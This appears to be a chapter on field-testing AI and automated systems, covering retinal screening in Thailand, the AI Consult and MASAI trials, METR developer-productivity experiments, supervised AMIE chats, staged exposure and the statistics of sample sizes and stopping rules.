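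*AI in the "Real World"* (Okolo, 2020) argues that the failures came from a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, and that much of this research should have been done before Google installed the program. This is right about the lighting and the connections, which a researcher could have checked in a few days with a camera and a laptop. But nobody could have watched nurses respond to rejected photographs until the nurses had a program that rejected them. The better argument for the study's timing is that it took place at 11 clinics, while changes were still fairly easy to make.

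### What happened to the screening program afterwards

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study, tested the program's accuracy on 7,651 patients as they came in to nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The program gave its results immediately, and regional retina specialists reviewed every photograph as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the program had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists. Its accuracy therefore remained high with live patients, at least on the measure the investigators chose.

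Practical difficulties remained. In the same study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight or a photograph that could not be judged. That would be a noticeable load for a screening programme with so few specialists. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the share of images rejected in Thailand, so a hospital planning its own programme could not rely on an average from other clinics. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, notes that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

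According to HIT Consultant, Google later licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand, and the model had by then supported more than 600,000 screenings. That figure is evidence of wide use, but we can't tell from it how many photographs the program rejected, or whether the clinics that adopted it had better rooms and connections than the first 11.

### Field tests of a disinfection robot

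Engineers who test a robot face many of the same problems with logs and field notes. *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, 2022) describes ten months of tests on the Kelo AD, a robot that disinfects rooms with six ultraviolet lamps. The light can injure people, so the robot has cameras covering all sides and switches the lamps off when it detects someone nearby. The researchers interviewed three of the developers who ran the tests and compared their accounts with the test reports and recordings.

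The company tested the robot in two ways. Two or three times a week, a developer took it into a real environment and tried to make it fail, with no formal plan. When a feature seemed stable, the team ran endurance tests, working full-time for a week from a written schedule. The robot repeated disinfection routes while the team measured how long they took and how reliably its parts worked, and checked whether anyone could have received too much ultraviolet light.

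The team could not test whether the robot detected people in every combination of distance, angle, posture and obstacle, so they grouped similar situations and concentrated on those near the limit of what the sensors could detect. For example, if the robot reliably detected a person at two metres and never at ten, most of the useful information would come from tests at distances in between.

The informal tests exposed faults that arose from the variety of real surroundings, including unusual situations that the company's risk assessment might have missed. Developers often invented new tests on the spot after something unexpected happened, so the records contain more variations than the written plan. Over the whole campaign, the formal incident reports mostly concerned hardware, while the test reports described more software failures, such as trouble navigating or detecting people. Either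 set of reports alone would give a misleading idea of what tended to go wrong.

The developers found it hard to keep the records together. The robot's software saved sensor data and other messages in log files, and developers matched these to test reports by hand, using dates, start times and file names. Ortega and colleagues analysed 37 reports covering 238 test runs. Only six reports named their log files, and those six covered 117 runs, about half the total. The company had built its own tool for linking requirements, faults and tests, but the small team used it only occasionally because they did not have time to fill it in.

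The team also found it difficult to decide whether the robot had passed a test. For example, the robot might follow its route perfectly but mistake a poster for a person and switch off its lamps. Navigation has worked, the safety system has erred on the cautious side, and part of the room has not been disinfected. A single pass or fail would hide most of this. The team could have set separate criteria for each component and for how they interact, but these are hard to write and take a lot of work to record. Early on, the developers often collected performance data first and planned to set the pass marks later. That makes sense while a team is still learning what its robot can do, but passing is weaker evidence that the robot meets a requirement if the pass mark was chosen after the results were known.

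### Workarounds, ignored alerts and overreliance

Some changes in behaviour appear only after people have used a system for weeks or months. Workarounds, the unofficial steps people take when a system gets in their way, are often the first. The Thai nurses used one when they edited rejected photographs. Editing can brighten a dark image but cannot restore detail the camera never captured. If the program then accepts the edited image, it logs a successful screening, and the quality check has failed without anyone noticing. Researchers can detect this by keeping the original photographs and comparing them with the edited ones.

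Alert fatigue develops when people receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. When most alerts are false, as with the updated Epic sepsis model, staff soon learn to doubt each new one.

The share of alerts that staff dismiss is easy to calculate but is weak evidence of whether they dismissed the right ones. Suppose a ward receives 300 alerts, of which 10 are correct, and staff dismiss 285. They may have acted on all 10 correct alerts and 5 false ones, or dismissed every correct alert and acted on 15 false ones, and the dismissal rate would be 95% either way. Investigators need to establish which alerts were correct and count how many of those staff dismissed. Interviews can then show whether staff had a good reason for dismissing a correct alert, for instance because they were already treating the patient.

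Overreliance is the opposite problem, in which people accept output they should have questioned. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a computer over other evidence automation bias. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a systematic review of 74 studies that found a consistent effect across several fields, including healthcare. Agreement between a user and a system is poor evidence of overreliance, because users ought to agree with a correct answer. Cases where the system was wrong provide better evidence, but they may be rare. An observer can also note whether the user looks at the photograph or the patient's notes before accepting a result.

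How carefully people check a system's results can change over time. A nurse may check every result in her first week and almost none by her sixth month, once the program has been right several hundred times. A study that ends after two weeks would record only the period when she was still checking carefully.

### Colonoscopy after doctors had become used to AI

People who rely on a system may also get worse at doing the work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the program.

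The investigators compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It remained after the investigators adjusted for patients' age and sex.

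The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had come to expect the program's help. But the centres also performed more colonoscopies in the second period: 1,382, counting those with the program, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier, and the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture.

The results with the program give some support to these explanations. Doctors who used it in the second period found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%), compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the program improves detection, as its makers intend, and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both later figures. But loss of skill could have done so too, because a doctor who moves the camera carelessly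 may never bring a growth into view for the program to mark.

The study is good reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not establish that the program caused the decline. It had no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced the program, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Randomly assigning centres would have made the comparison stronger. The investigators also did not follow the doctors through a longer period without the program, so they could not distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a lapse in attention that would disappear after a few weeks of unaided work.

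## Field experiments that compare work with and without the system

The Polish colonoscopy study lacked a comparison group, meaning similar people who do the same work in the same months without the system.

Success stories need a comparison group too. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits AI Consult, a program that checks her notes as she works, with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. She may well be right, but nobody can observe what she would have done without the program. The story also omits patients for whom the program made no difference or gave bad advice. Investigators could follow thousands of patients whose clinicians use the program and thousands whose clinicians don't, then compare how often things went wrong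 in each group.

A field experiment assigns people, cases or sites to groups with or without the system, usually at random. If clinicians chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic or careful might choose the system, and their patients might do better because of the clinicians rather than the system. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure.

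### Choosing what to randomise

Investigators can randomise individual cases, so that the same worker handles some with the system and some without it. This usually gives the most information per case, because differences between workers largely cancel out. But workers learn from the system. If it reminds a clinician to check one pale child for anaemia, she may remember to check a later one when the system is off. This spillover, which trial researchers call contamination, makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the system's effect.

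If researchers randomise workers instead, each clinician either has the program throughout or never has it, so what she learns stays with her own group. Some spillover remains because colleagues talk and take over each other's patients at the end of a shift. Randomising whole sites prevents most of this, but studies rarely have many sites. With eight clinics in each group, one unusually good clinic can noticeably change the result.

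The last option is to randomise the start date, which is called a stepped or stepped-wedge design. Every site begins without the system and switches to it on a date drawn at random, until all of them have it. This suits an organisation that has decided to install the system everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. Suppose four clinics switch one at a time, in January, April, July and October. In May, two clinics have the system and two don't, so investigators can compare them in the same month, and can also compare each clinic before and after its own switch. More clinics use the system as the year goes on, so an unrelated trend, such as a seasonal fall in infections, can look like an effect of the system. The analysis therefore has to estimate the trend separately.

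### Why grouped patients count for less

Patients who see the same clinician tend to have somewhat similar results, because they share that clinician's habits and skill. A second patient from the same clinician therefore adds less information about the system than a patient from a new one. When investigators randomise clinicians or sites, they have to increase the number of patients by the design effect:

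Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of patients in each cluster, a group that shares a clinician or site. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike outcomes are within a cluster. It is 0 if outcomes in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all patients in a cluster have the same outcome.

A randomised trial of AI Consult was planned on the assumption of about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5. These figures imply an intracluster correlation (ρ) of about 0.0056. Even this small correlation increases the required number of patients by 50%. A ρ of 0.05 would have given a design effect of 5.45.

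The trial analysed 9,347 patients, who at a design effect of 1.5 provide as much information as about 6,200 independent patients. If the investigators had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with about 584 patients in each and the same ρ, the design effect would have been about 4.3, and the patients would have provided only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones. In practice, ρ would probably differ between clinicians and clinics, so planners need an estimate for the unit they intend to randomise.

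### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the results of a trial at 16 clinics that Penda Health, a private company, runs in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients there. As they fill in the electronic record, the decision support system, AI Consult, sends their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The clinician decides whether to follow the advice.

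The investigators randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to work with AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers who did not know each patient's group telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors on an expert panel judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group.

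Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds ratio was 0.77, and a ratio below 1 favours AI Consult. (For rare events, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates.) The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no difference, so the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

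Patients with and without the program were spread unevenly across clinics, which probably explains why the adjusted result is in the opposite direction from the unadjusted one. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the program and 401 without it, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Suppose the program lowers the failure rate from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1.0% to 0.8% at another. If the first clinic supplies 3,000 of the 4,000 patients with the program and only 1,000 of the 4,000 without it, the overall failure rates are about 2.5% with the program and 1.8% without it, so the program looks harmful overall even though it helped at both clinics.

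Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimate of the absolute effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. The comparison group had about 20 failures per 1,000, so 13 fewer would be more than a modest benefit. However, the interval for the odds ratio narrowly excludes a halving of the failure rate.

The program had a clearer effect on the written record. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with AI Consult. The results for diagnoses and the completeness of notes were similar. Some of this improvement may come from fuller notes, since the program comments on what the clinician writes. Several direct measures of care showed no clear change. For example, 76% of patients with a fever received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it.

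Spillover may have made the two groups more alike. The investigators excluded 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. An earlier rollout to about half of Penda's clinicians had ended four days before the trial began. Any of those clinicians who joined the comparison group would have started with what they had learned in the previous 11 weeks.

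### How many patients a trial needs

Investigators choose a sample size by deciding what difference they want to detect and how sure they want to be of detecting it. Most aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. Most also use a 5% significance level, which limits the chance of such a result when there is no difference. For two event rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is:

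Patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The Kenyan trial aimed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, for which the formula gives about 2,310 patients per group. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises the total for both groups to about 7,700. The investigators planned for 9,000.

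A trial would need about 81,000 patients per group to detect a difference between 2.2% and 2.0%, before any allowance for clustering. The sample has to be this big because the difference is a fifth as large and the formula divides by its square. A design effect of 1.5 raises the requirement to about 121,000 per group, or 242,000 in total.

Penda could not reach that target just by running the trial longer. If the same clinicians saw more patients, m would grow and so would the design effect. About 51 clinicians could never provide more information than about 9,100 unrelated patients (51/0.0056), however many patients each clinician saw. The trial would need far more clinicians, roughly 2,700 if each saw 90 patients.

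Hospital admissions and deaths are more important outcomes, but they are even rarer. They occurred in 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it, far too few to compare. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Similarly, the formula gives about 61,000 patients per group, before adjusting for clustering, to detect a one-quarter fall, from 0.36% to 0.27%. The investigators and their partners decided against extending the trial.

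### What an earlier study showed about rollout and training

In the rollout that ended just before the trial, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 39,849 visits from that rollout. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the program. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

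In that first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4.3%, with a confidence interval that included no effect. Penda had trained clinicians at the start but had done little else to encourage use. At first, clinicians with the program left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the program ran without showing its warnings. Clinicians who could see the warnings were therefore often ignoring or missing them.

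Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the program had slowed down because so many people were using it at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the warnings so that they no longer recommended tests its clinics could not do. It then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

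The 13% reduction is therefore the combined effect of a faster program, better warnings and active coaching. Korom and colleagues present the improvement as evidence for coaching, but the study cannot show how much each change contributed, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. To measure the effect of coaching alone, Penda would have had to randomise it among clinicians who already had the program. Nobody offered clinicians additional incentives to use AI Consult in the later trial, so the trial's results may be closer to what a clinic would get by just switching the program on.

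Clinicians also learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the program's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the responses, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the comparison group. This learning is useful for patients and is also a good reason to randomise clinicians rather than individual visits.

The two studies can both be right, because most of the errors the doctors recorded did not lead to treatment failure. The figures in Korom and colleagues imply treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it, roughly 7 fewer per 100 visits. If one such error in 50 led to treatment failure within two weeks, preventing 7 errors per 100 visits would prevent only about 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients per group to detect that difference, even before accounting for clustering. In the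 earlier study, 3.8% of patients with AI Consult and 4.3% without it said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A trial large enough to study missed cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening was more than ten times as large as the Kenyan trial, and it randomised individual women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result for 105,934 women. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study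 shows*.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some were already visible at the screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (about 82 cancers), and the standard group had 1.76 (about 93). The ratio of the rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

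MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than an acceptable amount. The investigators had set the limit at 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI method passed. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the best single estimate, but the trial does not establish a reduction because the interval includes an increase. By the formula above, a trial would need about 590,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction.

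Screening detected more of the cancers in the AI group, with a sensitivity of 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Based on the reported rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. If most of the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help show how many women benefited from earlier detection.

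Few medical AI studies are close to this size. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) used language models to sort entries in the US registry of clinical trials and identified 8,532 AI studies. Of these, 30.5% were randomised, and the median study enrolled 193 participants. A trial with 193 people split evenly into two groups could reliably detect a fall in complications from 20% to 6%, but would probably miss one from 20% to 15%.

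### Measured and perceived speed in software work

Experiments on working speed need far fewer cases, because every task has a duration and investigators don't have to wait for rare events. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised 246 tasks among 16 developers. The researchers work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The developers had an average of five years' experience on the projects, which were large and publicly available.

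Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the language models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their own working time, and screen recordings helped the researchers check that the developers had followed the rules.

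Because the tasks were fixed before the coin toss, using AI could not change what counted as a task. Other field experiments have counted the lines of code written or the changes submitted, and both counts can rise without more work getting done. For example, an AI tool may write long-winded code, or a developer may split one change into three.

| Estimate | Change in working time when developers could use AI |
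|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning researchers' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers still believed that AI had saved them time after it had, on average, slowed them down, so a survey alone would have given the wrong answer. This is also a reason to be cautious about Penda's survey, in which every clinician who had AI Consult and responded said that it had improved their care.

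An earlier experiment with a set task gave a very different result. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write an HTTP server, a basic program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Some of them used an AI assistant called GitHub Copilot, and Becker and colleagues cite a speedup of 56%. They point out that the task was simple, came with tests that showed programmers what to aim for, and probably resembled many examples in the model's training data. The developers in Becker and colleagues' own study worked on projects they already knew well, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this kind of work. They do not claim that AI slows down developers in general.

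### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). The first study had found a slowdown, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

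METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Random assignment makes the submitted tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it doesn't affect which tasks developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 70% on the other two, an average saving of 18%. If she withholds those two from the experiment, it can measure a saving of only 5%, even with perfect randomisation.

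*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, supports this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The speedup may well have been larger still on the withheld tasks, but no analysis of the submitted tasks can confirm that.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short and AI would seem less useful than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without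 AI.

METR thinks that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than its first study suggests, but it calls the new data only very weak evidence for how much more. The change from 19% more time with AI to 18% less is not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved, because the tasks and the pay also changed and the confidence intervals are wide.

One alternative is to randomise developers, so that each uses AI for all their tasks or none. This would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and differences between developers would make the estimate less precise. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which researchers set the tasks. Setting the tasks would remove the developers' choice, but also some of the realism that made the first study valuable.

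### When the model changes during a trial

Suppliers may update a model several times during a trial that lasts for months. Rokach observes that AI trials often test "moving targets" for this reason. A comparison group working in the same months still controls for outside trends, but the measured effect is an average over versions. If the first version cut errors by 20% and the second had no effect, a trial that used each for half its patients would show a cut of about 10%, which is not the effect of either version.

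Investigators can prevent this by freezing the model, provided that the supplier keeps the old version available and nobody finds a fault that has to be fixed. Otherwise they need to record the exact version used for each case, along with any change to the instructions or warning levels, and analyse the versions separately, which leaves fewer cases for each. If an update comes halfway through, the confidence interval for each half is about 1.4 times as wide as for the whole trial, a serious loss of precision if the trial was barely large enough. Updates cause more trouble in a stepped design, because later versions coincide with later dates and with more sites using the system.

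In the earlier study, Penda made most of its changes in the first month and based the main results on the following weeks. The report of the later trial lists a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled on 22 April, so either the model changed in the early weeks or the label is imprecise. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that time and expect newer models to do better. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then, a hospital choosing a program might well have been considering a newer version.

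### How far a result carries to other sites

Randomisation makes the groups within a trial comparable, but the trial's sites may still differ from others. All 16 Kenyan clinics are in or around one city and belong to one private company, and they share a record system and regular quality checks. In 2019 and 2020, Penda introduced reminders based on fixed rules, and within a year adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that these high standards left AI Consult less room to help, and that clinics with fewer resources might benefit more. That is plausible, but such clinics may also have slower connections, or too few staff to write notes during the visit and coach one another, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

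The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, which is some evidence that no single clinic produced the adjusted result. The trial included no public or rural clinics, so it provides little evidence about them. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers add that wealthier countries with high standards of care would need their own evaluation.

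How well a result applies elsewhere also depends on what the system replaces. In Sweden, the AI method allowed one radiologist instead of two to read most mammograms. In a country where a single radiologist already reads each one, the same program would save little reading time, and its main benefit would have to come from the areas it marks. MASAI compared the whole method with double reading, so it provides only indirect evidence about using the program with single reading. A screening service in such a country could first run the program silently to check its accuracy on local images, then introduce it at clinics in random order.

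## Protecting people while a field study runs

In most field studies, investigators learn the most about situations that laboratory tests cover badly, such as unusual patients or a busy junction in heavy rain. But they also have the least evidence that exposing people to the system in those situations is safe. In a stepped trial, for example, the first clinics to receive a program expose their patients to its mistakes before anyone knows how common those mistakes are.

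Investigators often protect people by leaving some of them out of the study. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms, at a primary care clinic in Boston. The investigators excluded anyone whose main complaint was about mental health, because earlier tests with simulated patients had not covered psychiatric problems. This protected those patients, but the investigators learned nothing about how AMIE would talk to them.

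### The objection to testing in production

Software engineers call a test on a live service "testing in production". *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* notes that the phrase can be considered an oxymoron for systems that can injure people, such as self-driving cars. Engineers test to remove dangerous defects before use, so a team that still expects to find such defects arguably should not put the car on the road. The paper calls for clear limits on when this kind of testing can happen.

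The objection is a good reason not to start with full exposure. But a developer who skips the field study and releases the system still exposes people, because the first customers then encounter the remaining defects with no supervisor and perhaps nobody counting the errors. Never releasing the system would avoid this but would also forgo any benefit it might bring. Developers usually compromise by exposing people in stages, starting with a few who are well protected and relaxing the protection only when the results justify it.

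### Stages of exposure

| Stage | Who could come to harm | What the team should show first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Few people, since nobody acts on the output, though a fault could disrupt live computers or leak data | Good laboratory results, and a copy of the system that cannot alter live records |
| Use with a supervisor | People the system serves or meets, if the supervisor reacts too late | Accuracy that held up on live inputs, and a supervisor who can notice and correct an error in the time available |
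| Restricted conditions | People in the chosen places and at the chosen times, without someone checking every action | Few serious errors under supervision, and a reliable way to keep the system within its limits |
| Small release | Ordinary users at a few sites | Safe results within the limits, and a tested way to switch the system off |
| Wider release | Everyone within the approved operating conditions | Safe results from the small release, and new sites similar to the old ones |

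Projects often combine stages. Companies that test self-driving cars, for example, commonly use a safety driver and a restricted area at the same time. Whatever the order, the team should set the pass mark for each stage in advance.

A small release limits the damage from a fault, but it may not reveal the fault. If a system seriously harms someone once in 2,000 uses, a release of 500 uses has about a 22% chance of including at least one such case. If the team then expands to 100,000 uses, it should expect about 50 cases. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the last stage.

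A team can also withhold some of a system's output, so that it can be evaluated without anyone acting on it. AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps to discuss with their doctor. It also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, which the investigators stored without showing it to the patient or the doctor. Physicians who did not know which plans came from AMIE later rated them as less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors' own plans, but found no significant difference in safety.

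### Live supervision in the AMIE study

Between April and November 2025, 100 adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. One of seven specially trained physicians watched each chat on a shared screen during a video call, with camera and microphone off. The physician had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

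- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop.

After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient then saw a different doctor as planned. The second doctor was a weaker check on AMIE, because in 16 of 60 completed surveys the doctors said they had not had a chance to read the chat or its summary.

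The investigators paused recruitment after the first ten patients, as planned. Hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. The investigators then resumed recruitment without changing the protocol.

The physicians did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they spoke up in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE was safe and feasible to use in this setting. The result is encouraging, but if 3% of all such chats needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none.

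There is even less evidence for each version of AMIE, because the team switched its underlying model after 50 chats. AMIE had become slow, so they replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. But the ten-patient pilot had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a short second pilot after the switch would have been safer.

The protection also affected who took part and how they behaved. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, so people with only a phone could not join. About half of the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits. Participants also knew that a physician was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think made them less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can change a chatbot's answers. Nobody in the study needed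 emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send patients there when they needed it.

### What supervision hides

When a supervisor steps in, nobody can observe what the system would have done next. AMIE might have asked about the emergency symptoms in its next message, or not at all. A safety driver who brakes for a cyclist cannot know whether the car's software would have braked half a second later.

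Suppose a safety driver takes over 40 times in 10,000 miles and has no collisions. If each takeover prevented at most one collision, the car would have had between 0 and 40 without the driver. Ignoring the takeovers gives the lowest estimate, while counting them all as failures may make the car seem less safe than it is if the driver was cautious. It helps to record the reason for each takeover and have independent reviewers judge how dangerous the situation was. As with shadow mode, engineers can also use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the takeover.

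Supervising also gets harder as the system gets better. A car that needs help once every 10,000 miles, at an average of 25 miles an hour, will drive for 400 hours between takeovers. The safety driver therefore spends ten full working weeks just watching, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Overreliance makes this worse. The AMIE supervisors who gave interviews described their role as mostly observational, and attention tends to drift in such a role.

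A failure during a field study can be fatal. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone.

A team can shorten shifts, put a second person in the car, or use a camera to check where the driver is looking. It can also measure vigilance by staging faults on a closed track or inserting errors into practice chats, then counting how many the supervisors catch.

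### Working out a stopping rule

AMIE's four criteria applied to individual chats. A stopping rule for a whole study sets in advance how many serious errors will halt it. Without one, investigators who have spent a year preparing a trial may find a reason to excuse each error.

Suppose the rule is to stop at the third serious error in the first 100 uses. If every use has the same chance p of a serious error, and one error does not make another more likely, then:

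Chance of stopping = 1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸]

The three terms in the square brackets are the chances of exactly zero, one and two errors. If the true error rate is 1%, they are 36.6%, 37.0% and 18.5%, which leaves about an 8% chance of stopping. If it is 5%, the chance of stopping is about 88%. The next table compares this rule with stricter ones.

| Rule for the first 100 uses | Chance of stopping if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% | If it is 5% |
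|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first serious error | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| Stop at the second | 26% | 60% | 96% |
| Stop at the third | 8% | 32% | 88% |

The right choice depends on what counts as a serious error. If an error could kill someone, a rate of 1% is far too high, and stopping at the first error makes sense. If an error would only waste an appointment, the third row may be reasonable.

Even a sensible stopping rule allows some harm. If a study of 100 uses stops at the third serious error, a system with a 5% serious error rate would make about 2.8 serious errors on average, instead of five. Finishing all 100 uses is also weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 2% error rate would get that far about two times in three.

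The rule also depends on people noticing the errors. If supervisors miss half of them, a true rate of 5% looks like 2.5%, and the chance of stopping falls from 88% to about 46%. Investigators need to recalculate the rule when they extend a stage. If they kept the limit of three errors for 300 uses, they would stop a system with a 1% error rate about 58% of the time.

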